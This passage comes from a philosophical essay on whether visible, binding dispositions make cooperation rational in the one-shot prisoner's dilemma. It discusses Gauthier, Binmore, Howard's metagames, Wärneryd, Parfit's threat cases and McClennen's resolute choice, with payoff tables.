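In this passage, then, the fallacy is a mistake about how well people can read one another. If people cannot read each other's dispositions, someone who thinks they can has a false belief about psychology, which is not a fallacy in the usual sense. The word "fallacy" better fits the claim that transparency creates a different game. The faulty inference would then be from "cooperation is an equilibrium when dispositions are visible and binding" to "cooperation is rational in the prisoner's dilemma", and it would be just as faulty if people could read each other perfectly.

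The newspapers show that people are not transparent. Gauthier agreed, and his claim about real societies depends on how often people misread each other. Newspapers cannot show how often that happens, because they report frauds that were discovered but not the ordinary bargains that both sides kept.

Beckmann, drawing on the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, has a better reason for doubt. A blush is informative because people do not blush on purpose. But if Ada is rational enough to choose her disposition by calculating its benefits, she can choose her signals in the same way, and she will send misleading ones when they benefit her. The philosopher Susan Hurley expects an evolutionary arms race between deceiving and detecting deceit, and Beckmann finds this plausible. He doubts, however, that a real person can deliberate freely about which disposition to have and then be disposed as if they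 had never had a choice.

People's sense that they are easy to read is poor evidence that they are. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich and his colleagues found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies.

Binmore's own theory of cooperation requires people to observe one another quite well. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argues that because Binmore relies on purely self-regarding preferences, he has to claim that hunter-gatherers monitored free riders reliably enough to enforce cooperation. In his 2006 article, Binmore argues that such monitoring takes little effort in a small, close-knit society. He says that when he lived in a village, his neighbours enjoyed keeping track of his eccentric comings and goings.

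There is no inconsistency here. Ada's neighbours can see whether she helped with the harvest and treat her accordingly next year. In Gauthier's case, Ben needs to know whether she will help before she acts, and he will never meet her again.

### If commitment and mind-reading were perfect

If everyone could bind themselves at will, and everyone else could see exactly how they had done it, Binmore's complaints about deceit and commitment would no longer apply. He might still ask what enforced the commitments.

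The different-game claim would survive a perfect lie detector. It would even be clearest in that case, because choosing a visible and binding disposition would then be a real move, open to every player. A perfect lie detector would therefore refute Binmore's argument from newspapers but not his argument about games. It also follows that no number of stories of successful deceit can show that transparent players are in a different game.

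In such a world, Gauthier and Binmore would disagree little in practice. Binmore granted in 1988 that people would often want to make unbreakable commitments if they could. Both could recommend that Ada adopt a disposition to cooperate with those who share it, and expect her to get 2 when she meets Ben. They would still disagree about whether this counts against defecting in the original table. Computer programs come closer to this world than people do, because a program's code can both show and determine what it will do.

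### Is the prisoner's dilemma the wrong model anyway?

The publisher's description of *Playing Fair* credits Binmore with showing that much of the literature offers "a faulty analysis of an irrelevant game". The claim that transparency creates a different game is about the faulty analysis. The charge of irrelevance is separate, because a game is irrelevant if people hardly ever play it, however well philosophers have analysed it.

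Binmore thinks people mostly deal with one another repeatedly, with no fixed last occasion. For such games he relies on the folk theorem, a result showing that players can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium by punishing anyone who defects. The theorem allows a great many equilibria, so a society needs a way to settle on one. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), Binmore proposes that norms of fairness evolved for this purpose among our prehuman ancestors. He defends a similar theory in his book *Natural Justice* (2005), the subject of his exchange with Seabright.

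Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, just as a dislike of cheating can. Suppose that after every round there is a two-thirds chance of another, so that Ada and Ben can expect three rounds in all. Let each of them follow one of two rules: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and defect from then on. Their expected totals, with Ada's first, are:

| | Ben cooperates until Ada defects | Ben always defects |
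|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates until Ben defects** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **Ada always defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If Ben follows the cooperative rule and Ada always defects, she gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the two further rounds she can expect. Her total is 5, and she would get 6 by cooperating throughout. But if Ben always defects, she does better to do the same. Ada is therefore no longer tempted to exploit Ben's cooperation, but she needs enough confidence that he will follow the cooperative rule to follow it herself.

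The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms prefers this game to the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the social contract in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). What other people are doing matters a great deal in a stag hunt. Binmore remarks in the 2015 chapter that what everybody is doing is sometimes a very good reason for doing the same, and he thinks this explains why scholars feel the need to resist the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. His mother had asked a different question, which was what would happen if everybody copied him.

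Binmore explains cooperation in the laboratory in a similar way. He writes in *Why do people cooperate?* that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, most likely because the situation triggers a norm from the repeated games of everyday life. He cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran an experiment among the Orma, an East African people, that let each participant contribute money to a common pool. Her research assistants at once recognized it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting contributions for projects such as building a school. The Orma contributed generously even though the experiment lacked the custom's strict enforcement.

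Surveys of many such experiments, mostly in Western societies, found that after repeated play with new partners, about 90% of subjects contributed nothing. Binmore takes this to show that people learn which game they are really playing. Participants in the experiment by Charness and his colleagues played only once, so they had no chance to learn this.

If Binmore and Skyrms are right, philosophers have spent too much time on the prisoner's dilemma, but that would not settle whether visible dispositions change the game. Someone could accept the different-game objection while thinking that one-shot dilemmas are very common, or side with Gauthier about how to play them while thinking that they are very rare. Gauthier's test case was a person who will face such a situation only once in her life. Repetition gives her no reason to cooperate, so pointing out that she is unusual does not answer him.

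## The game of choosing a visible disposition

When Ada and Ben choose dispositions before they act, an ordinary payoff table can describe their choice. The rows and columns are dispositions, and each cell holds the payoffs from the acts that a pair of dispositions produces. Gauthier compared two dispositions, but the table should also include a third, cooperating with everyone, because a defector hopes to meet someone who has it.

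So suppose each player can choose to always cooperate, to always defect (as a straightforward maximizer does in this game) or to be a constrained maximizer. They choose at the same time, and then each sees what the other has chosen. Whatever makes the dispositions binding, assume that it works. Ada's payoff comes first:

| | Ben always cooperates | Ben always defects | Ben is a constrained maximizer |
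|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada always cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Ada always defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ada is a constrained maximizer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells without a constrained maximizer repeat the original table. A constrained maximizer cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, so each gets 2, and defects against a defector, so each gets 1. Two constrained maximizers cooperate because Gauthier assumes that each will expect the other to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Danielson favours a harsher rule. Under that rule, Ada would also defect against an unconditional cooperator, and the bottom left cell would be 3, 0.

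No disposition in the table strictly dominates another. Always defecting pays best against an unconditional cooperator but worst against a constrained maximizer, where it pays 1 and the other two dispositions pay 2. The only weak dominance is that of constrained maximization over unconditional cooperation. They pay Ada the same unless Ben always defects, in which case constrained maximization pays her 1 and unconditional cooperation pays her 0.

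Two cells are equilibria. If both players are constrained maximizers, each gets 2. A player who switched to always defecting would get 1, and one who switched to always cooperating would still get 2. If both always defect, each gets 1 and neither can get more by switching. In every other cell, at least one player would gain by switching. For example, a constrained maximizer facing an unconditional cooperator could raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by always defecting. There are also equilibria in which players randomize between constrained maximization and unconditional cooperation, as long as neither chooses unconditional cooperation more than half the time. Both players cooperate in these equilibria too, so every equilibrium ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

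One way to choose between the two is to delete weakly dominated options repeatedly. Deleting unconditional cooperation first leaves the two-by-two game that Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, presents as Gauthier's disposition game, with these same payoffs. Two constrained maximizers get 2 each, and every other pair gets 1 each. In this game, constrained maximization weakly dominates always defecting, so deleting always defecting leaves only mutual constrained maximization.

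This argument is less secure than the one for defecting in the original table. Let *u* be the chance that Ben is an unconditional cooperator and *r* the chance that he is a constrained maximizer. Always defecting then gives Ada *u* − *r* more than constrained maximization does. In a village with more unconditional cooperators than constrained maximizers, she does best to always defect. She can rule out always defecting only if she is confident that Ben has already dropped unconditional cooperation, but he dropped it because she might always defect.

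Still, this table is not a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting does not dominate and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Inside each cell, though, the players act in the original game, with the original payoffs. In the cell where both are constrained maximizers and both cooperate, Ada would get 3 if she could defect while Ben went on cooperating. She cannot do that in the larger table, because Ben would see any disposition that led her to defect against him, and he would defect too. The payoff of 3 appears only where a defector meets an unconditional cooperator.

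One of Ada's options strictly dominates another if it gives her a higher payoff in every column. Each column of the original table fixes Ben's act, but in the larger table it fixes only his disposition, so his act can vary with Ada's choice. That is why defecting strictly dominates when the players choose acts, yet mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when they choose dispositions.

### How stable is mutual defection?

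Transparency permits cooperation but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If Ada is sure that Ben will always defect, she gets 1 whether she always defects or becomes a constrained maximizer, so she has no reason to change.

But Ada also loses nothing by becoming a constrained maximizer, and once she has, Ben raises his payoff from 1 to 2 by joining her. In a stag hunt, by contrast, the first player to move towards cooperation does worse if the other doesn't follow. If Ada is certain that Ben is not an unconditional cooperator, even a tiny chance that he is a constrained maximizer makes the switch worthwhile. So within his own game, Gauthier has a fairly good answer to the worry about mutual defection, but it requires players to see each other's dispositions perfectly. A translucent constrained maximizer sometimes mistakes a defector for another constrained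 maximizer and gets 0, so moving first lowers her expected payoff.

A more serious difficulty is that two constrained maximizers may each expect the other to defect, in which case the bottom right cell becomes 1, 1. Always defecting then weakly dominates constrained maximization, since it yields 3 instead of 2 against an unconditional cooperator and the same payoff against everyone else. Every equilibrium of this altered game ends in mutual defection. The case for constrained maximization thus depends on the payoffs in this cell, which the definition of a constrained maximizer does not determine.

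### Rules that refer to each other

The trouble is easiest to see with simpler rules. If Ada's rule is "do what Ben does" and Ben's is "do what Ada does", they satisfy both rules whether they both cooperate or both defect, and the rules don't determine which. If Ada's rule is "do what Ben does" and Ben's is "do the opposite of what Ada does", no pair of acts satisfies both. The Encyclopedia uses these two pairings to show that it is hard to say which strategies are possible for transparent players. Computer programs can have the same problem. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that two programs that each try to simulate the other will run forever.

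Wärneryd also objects that the list of dispositions is incomplete. Even with only constrained and straightforward maximizers to respond to, a player could also cooperate with both, or defect against constrained maximizers and cooperate with straightforward ones. Adding these two dispositions leaves the original two only partly defined, because nobody has said how a constrained maximizer treats the new ones. Specifying those responses creates more dispositions, and the responses to these must then be specified too.

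No list of rules can contain every possible way of responding to the rules on it. Given any list, we can construct a rule that is missing from it. Against each listed rule, the new rule does the opposite of what that rule does against a copy of itself. With the three dispositions in the table, the new rule defects against unconditional cooperators, cooperates with defectors and defects against constrained maximizers. The new rule and any listed rule treat that listed rule differently, so the new rule cannot be on the list. The mathematician Georg Cantor used this method to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Three rules allow eight ways of responding to them, and the number of possible responses always exceeds the number of rules.

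This matters because whether a set of choices is a Nash equilibrium depends on what else each player could have chosen. If there is no complete set of strategies, then "the game in which players see each other's strategies" does not describe a game, and it makes no sense to ask for its equilibria. The nine-cell table does describe a game, but only because it is limited to three dispositions.

Gauthier's defender can say that it hardly matters which other dispositions are on the list. A new disposition could get 3 from a constrained maximizer only by defecting while she cooperates, and a player who sees dispositions perfectly never lets that happen. This seems right wherever her response is well defined. Wärneryd grants that this makes the argument tempting, but thinks it misleading because someone still has to specify the strategies. A constrained maximizer cannot simply match the act of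 a player committed to doing the opposite of whatever she does.

### Nigel Howard's metagames

The Encyclopedia credits Nigel Howard with probably the first systematic study of such rules. In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), he avoided the circle by arranging games in levels, where a rule at one level may respond only to choices at the level below. He called these games metagames. The political scientist Michael Taylor sets out the payoff tables in *The Possibility of Cooperation* and explains why he rejects Howard's theory.

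In the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest-level game, Ada and Ben each choose an act. One level up, Ada still chooses an act, but Ben chooses a rule for responding to it. This is the game Hume's two farmers play, in which every equilibrium ends in mutual defection.

At the next level, Ada chooses a rule for responding to Ben's rule. Since Ben has four rules and she can cooperate or defect against each, she has sixteen. Three of them are enough to show all the equilibria, which are in bold:

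| | Ben always cooperates | Ben always defects | Ben copies Ada | Ben does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada always defects** | 3, 0 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Ada cooperates with "always cooperate" and "copy" only** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | 3, 0 |
| **Ada cooperates with "copy" only** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | **2, 2** | 3, 0 |

This is the first level at which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as in the nine-cell table, but both players prefer the other two, in which Ben copies Ada. The last rule in the table weakly dominates the one above it because it gets Ada 3 rather than 2 against an unconditional cooperator and the same payoff otherwise. Howard therefore expected Ada to choose the last rule and Ben to copy her. According to Taylor, Howard also proved that adding more levels produces no new equilibrium outcomes.

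The middle rule is the closest to constrained maximization, because under it Ada cooperates exactly when Ben would cooperate in return. The last rule is essentially the one that Danielson favours. So the metagame solution does produce cooperation between Ada and Ben, but not of a kind Gauthier would have wanted, because Ada would exploit a more trusting partner.

The levels give every pairing a definite outcome. Ada's response to Ben's rule determines her act, and his rule applied to that act determines his. Two players can't both copy each other, because only one of them has a rule that responds to acts.

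The drawback is that the players are no longer in the same position, because one must respond to acts while the other responds to rules. Swapping their roles gives a mirror-image game that also has a cooperative equilibrium, but the theory does not determine who takes which role. Taylor notes that if both use rules of the same level, some pairings again have no determinate outcome.

Ada's sixteen rules are also her complete plans for the earlier case in which Ben nailed his rule to the gate and she read it before acting. Each gives her response to every one of the four notices he might post. Howard's second metagame is the table for that situation, where one player commits to a rule and the other sees it before acting.

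This is close to Taylor's own objection, which he considers decisive. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without binding agreements, the players choose independently. However much they reason about metagames, each must in the end cooperate or defect. A referee could make their strategies depend on each other by collecting both, comparing them and ensuring that each rule responded to the other as stated. But Taylor says this amounts to letting the player with the conditional rule choose after the other player. And if the players could make binding agreements, they would agree to cooperate, and explaining their cooperation wouldn't require metagames.

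Taylor also complains that Howard never settles the rules. At some points the players choose separately and merely behave as if they had correctly predicted each other. Nothing then links Ben's act to Ada's, and the dominance argument still applies. At other points the players seem to bargain, or to act after seeing what others have done, and then they are not in the prisoner's dilemma. This is the different-game objection applied to another theory of cooperation, and it doesn't depend on whether people can read faces or keep promises.

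Nigel Howard may not have needed to disagree about how rational players should act. He later called his metagame solution descriptive, not normative (Howard 1976), and a theory of how people actually reason can be right even if their reasoning is mistaken. But Taylor reads Howard as trying to repair a breakdown of rationality in the ordinary analysis of the game, and changing the game would not repair that.

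### Seeing only part of a rule

Wärneryd keeps both players on the same level by letting each see only which of a few classes the other's rule belongs to. With two classes, a rule specifies only two acts, one for each class, so each player has exactly four possible rules.

Suppose the first class contains only the rule "cooperate with the first class and defect against the second", and the second class contains the other three rules. If Ada and Ben both choose the rule in the first class, each sees this and cooperates. If one of them switches to another rule, the other sees a rule from the second class and defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. There is no circularity, because the rules respond to class labels that are fixed in advance. It is also an equilibrium for both players to choose the rule that defects against both classes,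 so seeing only the class does not rule out mutual defection either.

Conditional cooperation doesn't require the players to recognize exact copies of themselves. In a second example, Wärneryd puts both rules that cooperate with the first class into that class, including the one that cooperates with everyone, and conditional cooperation is still an equilibrium. Ada needs to know how Ben would treat a cooperator, which she can know without knowing his whole rule.

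More classes allow much less even bargains. Wärneryd proves that in any two-player game with finitely many acts, players who see classes of rules can get arbitrarily close to any achievable pair of payoffs in which each does better than the worst the other could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that worst is 1. Suppose Ada and Ben aim to both cooperate 60% of the time and to have Ada defect alone the other 40%. She averages 2.4 and he averages 1.2, which is barely better than mutual defection. With suitable classes, some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to these averages. Visible rules may therefore get Ben out of mutual defection without getting him a fair share, and fairness was part of what Gauthier wanted to explain.

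Wärneryd notes that the construction can also describe contracts with a delegate or visible commitments about how to act. He doubts that it describes people, because defectors would gain by copying any visible mark that conditional cooperators shared.

### Can rational players both choose constrained maximization?

The table assumes that two people choose at once, whereas Gauthier, as Sobel pointed out, has each person treat everyone else's disposition as fixed. Gauthier's approach makes sense for someone moving to a village where habits are already settled. Ada can estimate how many people of each kind live there, and if constrained maximizers outnumber unconditional cooperators, she should become a constrained maximizer too.

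In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Maarten Franssen suggests that Gauthier's argument covers only such cases. He first improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and working out how well translucent players must read each other. He then considers two rational players who face each other, and finds that both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

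No disposition in the nine-cell table is strictly dominant, so Ada's best choice depends on Ben's, and his depends on hers. She cannot rely on the proportions of dispositions in a population, because Ben is the only other player and he hasn't decided yet. To reach mutual constrained maximization by deleting options, each has to trust the other to make the same deletions in turn, and believe that two constrained maximizers will cooperate when they meet.

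With more players, constrained maximization may not even be an equilibrium. Sobel gives a three-player example. Adapted to the payoffs used here, each player starts with 1, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises each of the others' by 2. If all three cooperate, each gets 4. If the third player, Cal, always defects while Ada and Ben still cooperate, they get 2 each and he gets 5. Ada and Ben can see that Cal will defect, but they still do better than the 1 each would get if everyone defected. If Ada copied Cal, Ben would have nobody left to cooperate with and would defect too, so her payoff would fall to 1.

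So two of the three do well to be constrained maximizers, while the third does better as a defector, and each would like to be the third. Gauthier had written that an arrangement will prove ineffective if it fails to exclude straightforward maximizers, and Sobel's example contradicts this. A stricter rule, "cooperate only if everyone does", would deter Cal, since defecting would then bring him 1 instead of 4. But Ada and Ben would have to be willing to give up their own payoffs of 2 to punish him.

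Franssen's criticism limits Gauthier's argument about what rational people would choose in the disposition game, and it would be just as damaging if that game were a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore's objection doesn't depend on Franssen's criticism, because even if every pair of rational players became constrained maximizers, they would have reached an equilibrium in a table of dispositions. Franssen does, however, analyse the choice of a disposition as a separate strategic situation, as Beckmann says a game theorist should.

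Joseph Heath raises a different difficulty in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*. Each player must be able to detect the other's disposition, and how well each can do so must also be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose Ada and Ben are constrained maximizers who can read each other's dispositions perfectly, but Ada wrongly believes that Ben is a poor judge of character and will take her for a defector. She sees that he cooperates only with people he expects to cooperate, so she expects him to defect, and she defects. If Ben knows about her mistake, he foresees this and defects too. They get only 1 each, even though both have read the other's disposition correctly. If Ada had known that Ben could read her disposition but been unsure whether he knew that she could read his, a similar doubt could have arisen.

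Heath also corrects an earlier version of Gauthier's argument for translucent players. That version counted any chance of cooperating as an advantage and ignored the risk of being exploited.

These points make transparency a much stronger assumption than "people can see what others are like", and they support Binmore's doubts about how well people can read one another. It is even harder for a whole society to have common knowledge of how well everyone can do this. Heath's condition has a more modest bearing on the claim that transparency creates a different game. What each player knows is part of the description of a game, and Heath remarks that standard rational choice theory doesn't assume perfect knowledge, since a person can be ignorant without being irrational. The prisoners can therefore be rational while knowing nothing of each other's dispositions. Giving them that knowledge, and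 knowledge of each other's knowledge, changes their situation rather than correcting their reasoning.

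## Whether acting on a rational disposition is itself rational

Gauthier can grant that Ada and Ben play a larger game when they choose visible dispositions, and that their cooperation is an equilibrium only of that game. But once Ada has her disposition, she still has to choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are then the original ones, and her choice won't change Ben's. If it is rational for her to cooperate at that point, then a rational person sometimes cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, even if she reached it through the larger game.

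MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, separates acquiring a disposition from acting on it by spreading the game over time. Ada first shows that she has a conditional cooperator's disposition, and Ben then shows his. Ben then cooperates or defects, and Ada chooses last, whether or not she knows what he did. The table of dispositions applies to the opening stage, where Ada benefits from acquiring the disposition. Whether it is rational for her to act on it at the end is a separate question.

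To answer yes, Gauthier needs a premise connecting the two, which we can call the bridge principle: if it was rational for a person to adopt a disposition, it is rational for her to do what the disposition requires, even when another act would pay her more. He commits himself to it in *Morals by agreement*, where his argument "identifies practical rationality with utility-maximization at the level of dispositions to choose" and then carries that standard over to particular choices. The principle leads back to the original game as follows:

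1. It is rational for Ada to become a constrained maximizer, and Ben has become one too.
2. Her disposition requires her to cooperate with Ben.
3. By the bridge principle, it is rational for her to cooperate with him.
4. When she acts, her options and payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma.
5. So it is sometimes rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although defecting strictly dominates.

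Step 4 holds only if Ada is still free to defect. A device that forced her to cooperate would remove one of her two options, so she would no longer be in the dilemma when she acted. The principle therefore has to justify her act without such a device.

### The threat-ignorer and the coconut

Parfit tests the principle on threats. Two people live on a desert island and are transparent to each other. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats whatever they cost him. He plans to enslave the other by threatening to blow them both up. She can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, because he will then see that threats are useless. She becomes one, and given everything she knows, this is the best disposition for her. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut.

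If she acts on her disposition, they both die. The bridge principle implies that refusing is rational, because it was rational to become a threat-ignorer. Gauthier at first accepted this, writing "We are unmoved", but he later revised the principle. Parfit distinguishes three versions of it:

- Version A: it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that this would make one's life go better.
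- Version B: it is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better.
- Version C: it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it now is making one's life go better.

Gauthier moved from A to B. Under B the islander may hand over the coconut, since the threat has shown her that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. Parfit therefore changes the story so that her disposition saved her life some time ago, perhaps because she would otherwise have obeyed an order that proved fatal. Acquiring it has then made her life go better, even if it kills her today, so B again implies that she should refuse to hand over the coconut. In case anyone thinks that death is no worse than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so she need only give up the coconut to be free.

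Gauthier would have to agree that she should now try to get rid of her disposition. But if keeping the disposition would be irrational, it is hard to see how it could still make her refusal rational. That pushes him to C, under which all that matters is whether the disposition is good for her at the time.

C handles the islander, but it no longer supports Ada's cooperation. Her disposition is useful to her while Ben is deciding how to treat her. Once he has decided to cooperate, it only makes her take 2 when she could have 3. Parfit makes the general point that trustworthiness may benefit us while we negotiate an agreement but not when we keep it. These times can overlap if Ada is negotiating her next agreement while she carries out this one, but a one-shot game has no next agreement.

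C also justifies too much. In what Parfit calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The father takes a drug that makes him temporarily and wildly irrational, so threatening him becomes pointless. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that the father is irrational. So Parfit adds that the robber saw the father take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, but all three versions make it rational because it flows from a disposition that is protecting the children at that moment.

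| Does the version make this act rational? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The islander refuses the coconut | Yes | No | No |
| She refuses it, and her disposition once saved her life | Yes | Yes | No |
| The drugged father burns his manuscripts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ada cooperates after Ben has chosen to | Yes | Yes | No |

Gauthier needs a yes in the last row and would presumably like a no in the other three. He could get these answers from a narrower principle, that it is rational to do something disadvantageous if another person correctly expected it and therefore acted in a way that leaves one better off on this occasion, even counting the disadvantage. Ben cooperates because he expects Ada to, and she ends up with 2 when she would otherwise have had 1. The bomber did not expect the islander to refuse, or he would not have threatened her. The robber gives up because he expects the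 father to keep the safe shut, and the manuscripts play no part in his decision.

This version fits the cases, but it needs a justification. Parfit considers someone who carries out a disastrous threat because her policy's expected value depended on her willingness to do so. He grants that it did, and asks why she should stick to the policy now. Ada faces the same question even though her policy succeeded, because she already has the benefit of Ben's trust and would gain more by betraying it. Gauthier cannot answer that betraying Ben would be unfair, because he was trying to derive fairness from self-interest.

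### Why believe the principle?

One of Gauthier's arguments is that people who accept his view of rationality do better than people who judge each act by its results. In an early version, he started from the ordinary self-interest theory, argued that it implies that we should believe his theory instead, and concluded that his theory is true. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, its implications about what we should believe don't matter.

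Gauthier later stopped using the ordinary theory as a premise, but the benefits of believing something are still not evidence that it is true. He had himself imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and had agreed that those beliefs would still be false. Parfit gives the example of a demon who rewards the belief that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

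It is also doubtful that believers in the ordinary theory would do worse. On that theory, Ada should become a constrained maximizer if she can, since doing so would have the best results for her, even though cooperating afterwards will be irrational. Gauthier could reply that nobody can intend to do what they believe will be irrational, as he claimed about nuclear retaliation. The drugged father is one counterexample, but his method has serious drawbacks, and it may well be easier to acquire a disposition if one approves of the acts it leads to. That would make Gauthier's view useful to believe, but again it would not make the view true.

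Gauthier also drew a more direct argument from nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The philosopher David Lewis thought it could be rational to form this intention but irrational to carry it out. Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention, and the acts are unwelcome side effects.

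This answer works less well for transparent players. Ben can see whether Ada will cooperate, so she cannot have the useful disposition without the disadvantageous act. But she can accept both without approving of the act. Similarly, someone who buys a house that is only for sale with a leaking roof can think the purchase wise and still dislike the leak.

### MacIntosh's dilemma

MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Preference's Progress* that the bridge principle counts against Gauthier's view once the other player has chosen. Ada gains most from being a constrained maximizer until Ben chooses, and from being disposed to defect afterwards. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition is most beneficial to have, she should then switch to the disposition to defect, and act on it. Ben can foresee this, so he has no reason to cooperate.

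Gauthier might answer that the right disposition is the one that does best overall, and that it includes not changing one's mind. MacIntosh replies that "overall" can only mean from now on, and what is best from now on changes once Ben has acted. He concedes that one could write a principle that counts only the disposition adopted before Ben's choice. Ada's cooperation might then be free and rational by definition. But someone would have to explain why the earlier calculation should override the later one, when the later one takes account of everything that has happened.

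Ada's disposition would give Ben no assurance if she would drop it at the last moment, so it has to last. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh finds two things that could make it last.

The disposition may be a mechanism, such as a hard-wired trait, a strong habit or a compulsion produced by hypnosis. Ada would still prefer to defect when the time came, but the mechanism would make her cooperate. This explains her act but doesn't justify it, so she behaves irrationally even though she had good reasons for arranging to do so.

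Or her preferences may have changed, so that she would now rather cooperate with Ben than exploit him. Her act is then rational in the ordinary sense, because it gets her what she most wants. But it is no longer constrained, and Gauthier insists that morality is a constraint.

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier should take the second option, and works out in *Co-operative Solutions* which preferences Ada would need. Liking mutual cooperation best isn't enough. If she and Ben choose in secret and each wants to cooperate only if the other does, neither has a reason to go first. Her new preference therefore has to depend on what Ben prefers, which she can see, and not on what he does. MacIntosh proposes a ranking that leads her to cooperate with people whose main preferences match her own, unless she expects them to defect. She can adopt it without waiting for Ben, since it never makes her cooperate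 with someone who would exploit her. But it lets her exploit unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's harsher rule did.

MacIntosh still held a version of this view decades later. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2022) argues that a person in a prisoner's dilemma must come to care more about keeping promises than about getting a short prison sentence, and rejects the charge that this change of heart is irrational bad faith.

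Binmore could accept that the disposition is either a mechanism or a change in preferences, since a mechanism is a commitment and new preferences change the payoffs. But neither option supports Gauthier, who needs cooperation to be rational for someone who still has the original payoffs and is free to defect.

But MacIntosh assumes that a free and rational act always serves the preferences a person has when she acts. The bridge principle contradicts this, so Gauthier could fairly say that the dilemma leaves out his view. He would then need to explain how Ada can act on a disposition that neither forces her nor changes what she wants.

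### Resolute choice

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, offers such an account. A resolute person works out which plan is best and then carries it out because it was the best plan. She does not reconsider halfway, even though she could abandon the plan and might get more by doing so. Ada cannot plan on getting Ben to cooperate and then defecting herself, because he would see it coming. Her best available plan is to cooperate with him, and because she is resolute, she carries it out.

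McClennen contrasts this with a game in which selfish players cooperate anyway. Ada and Ben each announce a choice and can revise it after hearing the other's. Once neither wants to revise, a referee carries out both choices. Neither can end up defecting alone, because the other would revise, so even a straightforward maximizer cooperates. Resoluteness matters when no referee makes each choice depend on the other. It would also lead two constrained maximizers to cooperate in the last round of a series whose length they both know, even though neither can gain anything from the other afterward.

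McClennen judges rationality by each person's own interests. Resolute people cooperate because it advances those interests, and he holds that they never choose an act when they prefer another at the time. Ada would rather have 3 than 2 if she compares only the outcomes, but she prefers to cooperate when she considers the act as a step in the plan that won Ben's cooperation. McClennen accepts that her preferences between acts then vary with the context, and argues that this can be rational because it is useful.

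MacIntosh objects that if a prisoner still wants the shortest sentence, she has no reason to keep her resolution. *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality* also points out that, under the ordinary theory, it can be rational for her to train herself to be resolute, even though the resulting acts would be irrational. Two people could therefore have the same resolve and behave the same way, and disagree only about whether they were being rational.

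McClennen's Ada still seems to have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, because her preference for cooperating is a conclusion she reaches by reasoning from those payoffs. A game theorist might object that her payoffs are different, since a full description of a game includes everything that motivates the players. But if we counted her conclusion as part of her payoffs, nobody could rationally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the truth about rationality. Defining payoffs by choices had the same problem.

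So McClennen describes someone who could be in the original game, free to defect, and cooperate for a reason. Whether that reason is good is still open. It is good only if the fact that a plan was best when Ada chose it still counts in favour of finishing it after the plan has served its purpose. This is the bridge principle again, applied to plans.

### Mutual benefit in place of best replies

Gauthier reviewed Binmore's *Playing Fair* in 1995 and challenged Binmore again in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), a chapter in the same volume as Binmore's "Why all the fuss?". In the chapter, Gauthier describes the game as only two people with two possible actions each. He adopts Binmore's terms "cooperate" and "defect" and agrees that each player maximizes by defecting, whatever the other does. He disagrees only with Binmore's next step, that defecting is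 therefore rational.

By 2013, Gauthier had given up the idea that rationality is maximizing at all. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that rational people should cooperate in realizing an agreed outcome instead of each looking for the best reply to the others. Paul Hurley, in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected essays, quotes the new standard, which is that a theory of rational interaction should give each person a strategy such that together they reach an outcome Pareto-superior to the one best replies would produce. Gauthier found it implausible that people could be fully rational and still forgo benefits that some could have had without making anyone worse off. In the dilemma, best replies give Ada and Ben 1 each, and mutual cooperation is the only outcome that is better for both.

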